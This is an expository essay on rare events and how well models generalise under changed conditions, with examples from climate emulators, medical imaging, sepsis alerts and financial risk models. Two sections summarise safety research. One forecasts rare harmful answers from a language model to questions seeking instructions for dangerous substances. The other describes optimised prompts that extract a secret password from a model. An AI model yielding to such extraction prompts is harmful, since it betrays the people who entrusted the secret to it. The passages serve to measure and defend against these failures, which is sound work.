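In related work on climate, a test on later years also missed a weakness. *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?* (Navarro, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines four neural networks that imitate slower physical climate models. When trained on data up to 2014 and tested on 2015 to 2023, most did at least as well as in their standard test. On a path of future emissions that was not in the training data, one network's error rose by as much as 137%, while another's never changed by more than 5%. Some of the increase may come from some emission paths being harder to imitate, not from a failure to extrapolate.

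### Making storms that have not happened

If the data contain no extreme storms, researchers can try to generate some. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north towards Canada in 2022. They looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have made it resemble Hurricane Sandy, which struck the east coast of the United States in 2012. Their weather model combines physical equations with learned corrections, and is designed so that a program can calculate how each change to the starting weather affects the final storm. The program adjusted the starting weather 1,000 times, moving the storm closer to the target. The altered Fiona turned west and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. Four other Atlantic hurricanes gave similar results.

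Such a storm can help emergency planners prepare, but the method gives no probability for it. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes to the starting weather, and none came close to the altered storm. The cold air aloft that strengthened it was near the limit of what weather balloons had recorded at that time of year. The model was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and Hakim and Agrawal do not know how much this matters. They describe a similar 2026 study by Whittaker and Di Luca, which altered the starting conditions of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest and produced a heatwave 3.7°C hotter than the most extreme of 75 ordinary simulations.

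Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, take the missing probabilities from outside the training data. They choose a measure of severity, such as the height of the tallest wave, and specify how often it should take each value, including values that the training data never reach. They train a model both to fit the recorded cases and to match this distribution. The distribution can come from physical theory or from other records that lack the detail needed for training.

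Chang and Sapsis also prove a limit on learning without such help. Their theorem covers models whose total error is smaller outside the extreme region than inside it, as one would expect when all the data come from outside. Such a model must get the distribution of severity wrong, by an amount that grows with its error on the extremes. If extremes make up 1 case in 1,000, a dataset of 50 cases has a 95% chance of coming entirely from outside the extreme region.

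The method is only as good as the distribution it is given. Chang and Sapsis allow analysts to assume a distribution when they have no better source. The extremes that the model then generates show what the assumption implies, but they are not evidence that it is correct.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of questions, and users may then send it billions a day. A harmful answer that never appears in testing could therefore occur often once the model is in use.

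Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test question than whether the model passed. A language model's answers vary, so a question that it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The method estimates this probability for every test question and extrapolates from the highest ones:

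1. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to a smaller share, such as the 1 question in 100,000 that a larger set would be expected to include.

The straight line corresponds to the exponential tail in extreme value theory, where ξ is zero.

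The main experiments used Anthropic models from 2024 and questions designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 questions and used the extreme value method to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

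These experiments mostly measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer that contained the key information, the method correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

Low probabilities can add up to a high risk. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single question was likely to produce a harmful answer.

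The forecasts assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model and that people may put it to new uses. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, because checking longer forecasts would have been too expensive.

Another approach is to make rare outputs more common and then correct for the change. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, using a small model that writes children's stories. They steered it towards unusual text, such as stories that are very hard to read, and gave each story less weight the more the steering had favoured it. If steering makes a story 1,000 times as likely, each appearance counts as a thousandth of one. The method can estimate probabilities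 too small for ordinary sampling to detect, but the researcher has to decide in advance what sort of rare text to look for.

### When a whole kind of failure is missing

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes when the straight-line forecast is wrong. If the tail has the assumed shape, the forecast tends to be too high, which is the safer error. But it can be too low when failures come from two sources and the test happens to include failures from only one.

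In one of two experiments on missing events, a program had to find its way across a small grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about 1 in 670 was full of them. A test of 100 layouts has an 86% chance of containing none with traps, while 2,000 layouts in use have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The program's results on layouts without traps carry little or no information about how it handles traps, so extrapolating from them does not help estimate the risk.

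In the other experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were ordinary tricks, but a few contained text that a search program had optimised to extract the password. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate the problem with a simplified version. The line predicted that the worst prompt had about a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

Their remedy is to train the model further until its failures follow the line. In the simplified version, this made the forecast accurate by making the model worse, and the predicted and actual chances of a leak both rose to about 98%. In the main experiments, they blocked any adjustment that would raise a risk. The squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt then fell about 60-fold, and leaks became far less likely. The test used new passwords, but training had already included the same kind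 of attack, optimised prompts. The remedy can therefore help with a kind of failure that developers know about but a small test is likely to miss, though the experiments provide no evidence that it would help with a kind nobody has thought of.

### Missing by chance or missing throughout

The source of the small test also produced trap layouts, so they were missing from the test only by chance, and the rule of three applies. If a test of 100 layouts contains no traps, the tester can put the share of trap layouts below about 3%, even without having heard of traps. More layouts from the same source would lower this limit or reveal a trap.

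After the turkey had been fed every day for 1,000 days, the rule of three put the chance of a day without a meal below 0.3%. That limit did not apply to day 1,001, because all the earlier days came before the farmer was ready to sell.

Tail exponents, extreme value theory and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues can go further than counting, but they also assume that the missing event is a larger or rarer version of events in the data, with the same causes. If that is true, these methods can make up for a shortage of extreme cases, at least for some distance beyond the record. If the event has a cause that was absent throughout the record, they will extrapolate from the wrong process, even though they may fit the existing data very well. The evidence then has to come from a place where the cause has operated, such as another ocean, or from knowledge of how the cause works.

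## Does a good test score carry over to new places and populations?

Sun and colleagues could test their storm forecasts in another ocean because they had records from both oceans. The medical equivalent is external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from a hospital, region or study whose data was not used to build it. The best-known examples date from 2018 to 2024 and involve image networks and statistical models that are small by today's standards.

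Most of these studies report the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### X-rays that identify their hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

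| Training images | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

All five external scores were lower than the held-out ones, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. Indiana had just 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise.

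The model trained on both sources had the best held-out score and the largest fall. It scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The mixed score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test set but only about a fifth of the other images. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861.

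A network could easily learn that rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital each image came from, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two training sources. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most small regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

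To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built artificial datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every dataset. Only its division between the hospitals varied, which made this a stronger test than the original comparison. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana.

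The original pooled model still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, at 0.815, although the margins of error overlap. A developer who chose by held-out score would have picked the model that did best there, but would have expected it to score much higher than it did.

Building a separate model for each hospital might not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network correctly identified which of the two an image came from in all 6,254 cases. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model trained only on Mount Sinai's images could use the make of scanner to help predict it.

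### COVID-19 and the limits of a second hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, as the start-up with the blood test did. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 408 images from a collection of COVID-19 cases, gathered from publications and websites, with 112,120 images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset, from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, in which the positive and negative images had more in common.

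DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two image datasets. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.70 or 0.76 on the other dataset, depending on which one was used for training. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance.

The researchers then edited individual images to see which features the networks used. When they pasted the left-right marker from a COVID-19 image onto a negative one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. The reverse swap had a smaller effect and left the estimate for the positive image at about 99%, so the network must have used other features too. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the estimate, because patients in the two sources tended to appear at different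 heights in the frame.

A difference in labels could also have caused the fall, since some patients who test positive have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, and simpler networks did no better.

Zech and colleagues also warn that a shortcut can survive external validation if it works in both places. Suppose men tested positive more often than women at both hospitals. A network that could recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray, as theirs could, would then score better at both by using it. In a more troubling case they describe, many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects the tube could score well in every hospital that treats the condition with one, and still miss the untreated patients who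 need a diagnosis.

More recent networks have the same problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several designs across four public collections of X-rays. The best had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94 on their own collections, and performance dropped on the others. The drops were larger on AUPRC, a measure based on how many of the images a model flags are truly positive. For networks trained on a Spanish collection, AUPRC fell by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, on two American ones. But AUPRC also falls when a disease is rarer, even if the model ranks patients equally well, so those figures may overstate how much the networks themselves got worse.

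### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

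Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the change of hospital does not explain the whole difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. One of its members said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two groups disagreed about what to predict. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which would help it detect sepsis that a doctor already suspected. The gap therefore seems to come from a new population, a stricter definition of success and something close to leakage.

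The second version of Epic's sepsis model did much better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests. The old version, which ran silently in the background, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. All four systems had adjusted the new model to their own past patients before using it, so the result does not show how well an unadjusted copy would perform at a new health system.

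Hospitals where the model had a similar AUC still needed different alert settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's setting. Even at the right settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

The way researchers count predictions can affect the test result as much as the choice of hospital. They usually take each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but staff see a new score every few minutes and have to decide whether to act. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version both ways over 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per patient and 0.62 when they counted every prediction.

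### Five trials of schizophrenia drugs

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues examined whether a model could predict which patients with schizophrenia would meet a standard definition of remission within four weeks. They had 217 facts about each of 1,513 patients from five international drug trials. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

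| Test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The patients used to fit the model | 0.72 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 |

The study is best known for finding that a model which looked good in one trial did little better than chance in the others. But 12 of the 18 points of lost accuracy were due to ordinary overfitting, and they were already lost when the team tested held-out patients from the same trial. A held-out test within one trial would have missed the remaining six points.

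Chekroud and colleagues suggest several reasons for the further fall, including differences between the patients and missing information about their lives. They also note that recruitment rules and treatment procedures can differ between trials but not between patients in one trial. These are hidden mechanisms for a model fitted to a single trial, although the study does not establish that they were the main cause.

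Two studies from 2025 found that predictions about schizophrenia can carry over. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* trained models on 594 patients with established schizophrenia and on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. The models predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% within the groups and 64% to 66% across them. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* used only 384 patients and 33 informative facts about each, and its predictions generalised. When the researchers added many uninformative facts, the predictions failed to generalise even with 1,414 patients. The 217 facts that Chekroud and colleagues used may therefore be part of the reason their predictions failed to carry over.

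### Accuracy on the line

These studies mostly measure how far one model's score falls in a new place. A developer who has several models also needs to know whether the one that scores best on held-out data will still be the best elsewhere.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether image classifiers' scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare them, would carry over to new photographs. They built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored lower on it, but their ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the leading models' advantage did not come mainly from fitting quirks of the old test, since they should then have lost it on the new one. Scores seem to have dropped because the new photographs were somewhat different and harder, despite the careful attempt to repeat the procedure.

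John Miller and colleagues later found a similar pattern across many datasets and kinds of distribution shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a positive correlation between models' accuracy on the original distribution and their accuracy on the new one. The pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because, on a graph with one point per model, the points lie close to a rising line.

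For example, suppose models that score 70%, 80% and 90% on the original data score 50%, 62% and 74% on the new data. Every model scores 16 to 20 points below its held-out score, but the ranking is the same, and each 10-point improvement on the original data corresponds to a 12-point improvement on the new data. Someone who knew this linear relationship could predict that a model that scores 85% on the original data would score about 68% on the new data.

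This is good evidence that a high held-out score gives some information about performance in new conditions. If it gave none, the points would be scattered with no slope. If models raised their scores mainly by finding better shortcuts, the line would often slope downwards. Much of what makes a model better on familiar photographs also seems to help with unfamiliar ones.

The pattern is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that copies of one network with nearly equal scores could differ widely under new conditions. On the line above, the typical gap of 0.1 points between copies would grow only to 0.12, far less than the gap they found on pixelated pictures. The line can therefore separate a weak model from a strong one, but it is of little use for choosing between two models with almost the same score.

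A developer also cannot work out from the original data alone how steep the line is or how far scores drop. Someone has to test at least a few models on labelled cases from the new conditions to find out. Researchers have drawn such lines only for shifts they had already sampled, so the pattern is weak evidence about a kind of event nobody has recorded.

### When the better model does worse

Sanyal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy on the line held for most datasets but not all. They reversed it in their own experiments by using satellite photographs in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the right label, and corrupting labels at random with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models with different designs and settings.

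Among models that had memorised every training label, including the corrupted ones, those with higher accuracy on the original distribution had lower accuracy on the new one. Without the corrupted labels, the relation was positive. Stopping training early, or otherwise preventing the models from memorising all the corrupted labels, also kept the relation positive, though weaker. In a simpler experiment with coloured digits, the relation was similarly positive at low levels of noise and negative at high levels.

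The likely reason is that a model can't learn a wrong label from the features that normally determine the right one, so it has to rely on irrelevant details of the mislabeled picture. Each detail has only a small effect, but a change in conditions can shift many of them at once.

Suppose a model gives equal weight to several irrelevant features, and new conditions push each one towards the wrong answer by 0.5 units on average. The pushes are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A case that the model used to get right by a margin of 5 units will then be wrong about 13% of the time with five such features, 87% with 20, and almost always with 100. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower limit on the error, which grows in the same way. In their simulations, more training data made the problem worse, because a larger dataset with the same rate of noise contains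 more wrong labels to memorise.

Their satellite experiment used far more label noise than a carefully prepared dataset would contain, and shortcuts alone did not reverse the relation. But results from the five artificial datasets of Zech and colleagues suggest that a strong enough shortcut can reverse it without added noise. The models trained on those datasets had held-out AUCs of 0.739, 0.807, 0.849, 0.860 and 0.899, from lowest to highest. Their matching scores in Indiana were 0.732, 0.703, 0.683, 0.650 and 0.641, which is the opposite order. The comparison is imperfect because each model had its own held-out set and the Indiana scores are imprecise.

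### Patients hidden by the average

Even when the line holds for a new hospital as a whole, it may not hold for every group of patients there. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented evidence of this at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. Jarvis reports in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that they found the best model in one setting could be the worst for 6% to 75% of cases in another. The 75% figure came from applying chest X-ray models from one hospital to patients at a second.

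They found these groups with a search method called OODSelect:

1. Train thousands of models on data from the first setting and measure each one's accuracy there.
2. Apply all the models to labelled cases from the second setting.
3. Look for a large set of those cases on which the models with the highest accuracy in the first setting tend to be wrong.

On such a set, the line slopes downwards, even if it slopes upwards for the second setting as a whole. This can happen without any model failing badly. Suppose model A gets 80% of cases right in a group that makes up three-quarters of the patients, and 100% in the rest. Model B gets 82% right in the large group and 74% in the rest. Model A has the better average, 85% against 80%, but is less accurate in the group that includes most of the patients. The "worst model" on a group may be only slightly worse than the others, so the 75% figure does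 not measure how many patients a hospital would misdiagnose.

Searching for such groups can exaggerate the effect, because it uses the same results to choose the cases and to measure the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 models and 20,000 patients, and a model's general accuracy has no bearing on whether it gets any of these patients right. By chance, about half of the patients will still show a slight negative correlation, averaging around −0.025, between a model's general accuracy and whether it gets that patient right. If someone groups those 10,000 patients and the models' mistakes on different patients are independent, most of the random variation cancels out and the slight negative trend remains. The correlation between general accuracy and accuracy on the group would then be about −0.93, although no real effect exists.

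A fair check would be to choose the patients using some of the models and see whether the reversal persists in the rest. A reversal produced by chance would disappear. According to Jarvis, the MIT team set aside the cases that models most often got wrong, so as not to confuse shortcuts with difficult cases. That doesn't rule out chance, since a case can be easy for most models and still enter the group by luck.

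The strongest reason to think some of the groups are real is that they match recognisable conditions. For example, X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital can check this on new patients. A group that nobody can describe is less useful, because staff would not know which patients belonged to it until they had the right diagnoses.

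### Predicting the fall without new answers

Labelled cases from a new place are often expensive, so researchers have tried to predict a model's accuracy there from unlabelled cases alone. One method uses the model's confidence. If the model is right on 90% of its original validation cases, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. If only 70% of the new cases exceed that level, it predicts 70% accuracy. Another method compares several models' predictions and treats more frequent disagreement as a sign of lower accuracy.

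*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It mainly measured whether a method's scores ranked models or datasets correctly, which is easier than predicting how far performance will fall. Most methods did well on artificial damage, such as added blur or noise, but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, different hospitals or a different mix of people. Earlier studies had tested the methods mostly on artificial damage, which made them look more dependable than they were.

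One likely reason is that blurring a picture removes information, which tends to make a model less confident as well as less accurate, whereas a shortcut can leave a model confident and wrong. Several models can also share a shortcut, so their agreement doesn't always mean they are right. For example, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' language models failed on nearly all the misleading passive sentences, so any two of them must have given the same answer on at least 92% of those sentences.

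No method that uses only unlabelled cases can work for every kind of shift, as the example of the swapped cats and dogs shows. Unless developers can rule out shifts like that one, they need the right answers for at least some of the new cases. A random sample of 500 would be enough to estimate accuracy in the new place to within about six percentage points.

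## What happened to forecasting models when conditions changed?

A hospital can test a model on 500 of its own patients before relying on it, but someone who forecasts markets or epidemics can't test a model on next year's data. The first evidence about new conditions therefore usually arrives when people already depend on the forecasts. A large error may then be a rare outcome of a process that has not changed, or it may come from a cause that was absent from the historical data or from many people acting on the same model at once.

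### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets, such as a popular bond and a less popular one, would move closer together. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official inquiry by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, reports that the fund returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and just under 20% in 1997.

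LTCM's profits were the main check on its models. The firm said its fund was about as risky as owning American shares without borrowing, and that its returns were almost unrelated to the share market. Lenders barely examined these claims, partly because of the partners' reputation and the fund's record so far. By August 1998 the fund held over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times the capital it had at the start of the year.

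On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors in many countries sold risky and illiquid assets, and price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, which was about 1.4% of its assets but 44% of the $4.1 billion in capital it had left at the end of July. In September, 14 financial firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a default, in return for 90% of the fund.

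Taleb says he heard at least two partners call the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning one ten standard deviations from the average. That figure is about right if the fund described its own risk correctly. Shares with an annual standard deviation of 15% have a monthly standard deviation of about 4.3%, and the 44% loss was about ten times that.

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb reasons as Fat Tony did about the coin, and argues that the partners' excuse was strong evidence against their model. Under a bell curve, a loss that large has a chance of about 1 in 10²³. Suppose someone had been 99.9999% sure of the bell curve, and had given the remaining one-in-a-million chance to a fat-tailed distribution that produces such a loss once in 10,000 months. After the loss, that person should put the probability of the bell curve at about 1 in 13 trillion.

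A fatter tail explains only part of what happened. The inquiry found that LTCM and others had estimated their models "during more stable periods", when different markets moved fairly independently and a fund could sell its holdings quickly, and both conditions ended together. A longer record would have included earlier government defaults and helped the fund judge how large a shock could be, but no earlier record could show what would happen when a fund of this size had to sell. In a few futures markets, LTCM held well over 10% of all outstanding contracts, and Taleb says that many imitators held similar trades. When they all needed to sell, their sales helped push prices against them.

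### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before 2008, American banks combined thousands of home loans into pools and sold securities backed by the borrowers' payments. Rating agencies used models of how earlier loans had performed to estimate how likely each security was to lose money. In 2011, the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that the rating agency Moody's had tested pools of ordinary mortgages in 1,250 simulated economic scenarios. Moody's did not give falling house prices more weight in those scenarios as prices reached record levels.

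House prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s, and this was the condition that had stayed fixed. Prices had fallen in some regions, but a pool of loans from many states seemed safe from regional falls. Taleb describes a friend who bought subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit histories) because a seller told him that 30 years of history showed the trade was safe. Lenders had made few such loans before the 1990s, so most of that history must have concerned other borrowers.

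A shared condition can make large losses far more likely. Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and a security loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 48 million. Now suppose house prices rise nine times in ten, when 3% of borrowers default, and fall one time in ten, when 23% default. The average default rate is still 5%, but the chance of a loss is now about 7%. An analyst with records only from years of rising prices would see a 3% default rate and have no reason to doubt the security.

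When house prices fell across the country after 2006, defaults rose everywhere. According to the Commission, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

The ratings also seem to have changed the loans. A lender that could quickly sell a loan into a highly rated pool had less reason to check whether the borrower could repay, so later borrowers were riskier than earlier ones with similar paperwork. This is the Lucas critique applied to credit, and it means the mortgage crisis involved both a condition missing from the data and many people relying on one model.

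### "Several days in a row"

Banks also used models to limit their daily trading losses. The usual measure was value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a bank would exceed on only a given share of days. Regulators checked these estimates by counting how often actual losses exceeded them.

A bad model can pass a count of this kind. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested a widely used method on four years of prices for 30 large American companies. The method assumed a bell curve and did well for losses expected on one day in 20, but it underestimated rarer losses. The table shows why by comparing a bell curve with Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the fat-tailed curve that Gelman's argument relied on.

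| Loss exceeded on | Bell curve, in standard deviations | Fat-tailed curve, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 20 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 day in 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.9 |

If the fat-tailed curve is correct, a bank that checks its bell-curve model against the first row will find it slightly too cautious. The serious error appears only in the last row, and a year of trading, about 250 days, is probably too short to reveal it.

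In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said that the firm was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was explaining losses at GEO, a Goldman hedge fund that traded shares and had lost 27% of its value that year (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*), although people often connect the remark with mortgages. Dowd and colleagues calculated that if losses follow a bell curve, one should expect to wait about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years for a single such day, compared with the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

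Under the fat-tailed curve in the table, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 300 years, so one such day is believable. But if the days were independent, three in a row would come less than once in a trillion years, so something must have linked them.

Later that year, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that the losses began when at least one large fund had to sell its shares quickly, which lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds and forced some of those to sell too. They had no access to the funds' accounts, so they simulated trading with borrowed money under a simple rule of the kind many funds used. The simulated portfolio lost about a quarter of its value in three days and regained much of that on the fourth. One would expect such a quick recovery if forced sales, rather than bad news about the companies,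 had moved the prices. The evidence is indirect, but forced selling explains the consecutive losses much better than bad luck does.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using searches to estimate current flu levels in the United States, where official figures on visits to doctors took a week or two to appear. Google's researchers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 weekly regional figures, beginning in 2003, and chose the 45 terms that fitted best. They then tested the model on later weeks, up to May 2008, which is a harder test than a random split. The model's estimates for those weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

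Flu had arrived in winter in every year of the data used to train and test Google Flu Trends. The researchers chose the model's search terms from 50 million candidates, many of which rose and fell with the season for reasons unrelated to illness, and they had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". When a new strain, H1N1, spread in the spring of 2009, the model largely missed it.

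After Google revised the model, its errors went in the opposite direction. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the following flu season they were at one point about double the official figure. Lazer and colleagues think changes to the search engine were a likely cause. For example, Google began suggesting further searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which would have increased searches about flu without any increase in flu. Alarming news reports may have had the same effect, and outsiders could not separate the two causes because Google did not publish the search terms.

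Both failures came from changes in the underlying process, rather than from extreme draws from a stable one. The first happened because the timing of the flu season had never varied in the training data, and the second probably because engineers were improving a different product. Lazer and colleagues also found that a simple projection from old official figures had an error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two cut Google's error by about half, so the searches contained useful information.

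### Loan losses in the pandemic

Banks estimate future loan losses partly from unemployment, because people who lose their jobs often stop repaying. Earlier recessions supported this. In 2009, when American unemployment was close to 10%, nearly 7% of credit card debt was overdue.

In April 2020, US unemployment reached 14.8%, the highest monthly rate since records began in 1948. Large American banks set aside tens of billions of dollars for the losses they expected. But according to Federal Reserve figures, the overdue share of credit card debt fell from about 2.7% at the start of 2020 to about 1.6% in mid-2021, and the banks later released much of the money.

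The government had never replaced so much lost income so quickly in a recession. It sent cheques to most households, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for several months and let many homeowners postpone their mortgage payments. Some of the fall in missed payments was only apparent, because lenders often recorded borrowers with postponed payments as up to date. But the amounts that banks wrote off also fell.

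A pandemic was a rare but foreseeable event, and a model could have included one and still gotten the losses wrong. The model did not account for the government's response, which changed the relation between unemployment and default. The mistake cost less than the one in 2008 because the model overestimated losses, although any lender that refused loans because of the forecast would have turned away people who could have repaid.

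### A break in the other direction

Trends can also break because progress speeds up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's language models predict text at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower number is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next piece.

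*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed held-out set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would suggest that steady growth in computing power brings slower and slower gains. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the basic finding that loss falls as a power of model size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. If a tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 11%, three such increases take it from 1.00 to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.70, with each drop smaller than the one before.

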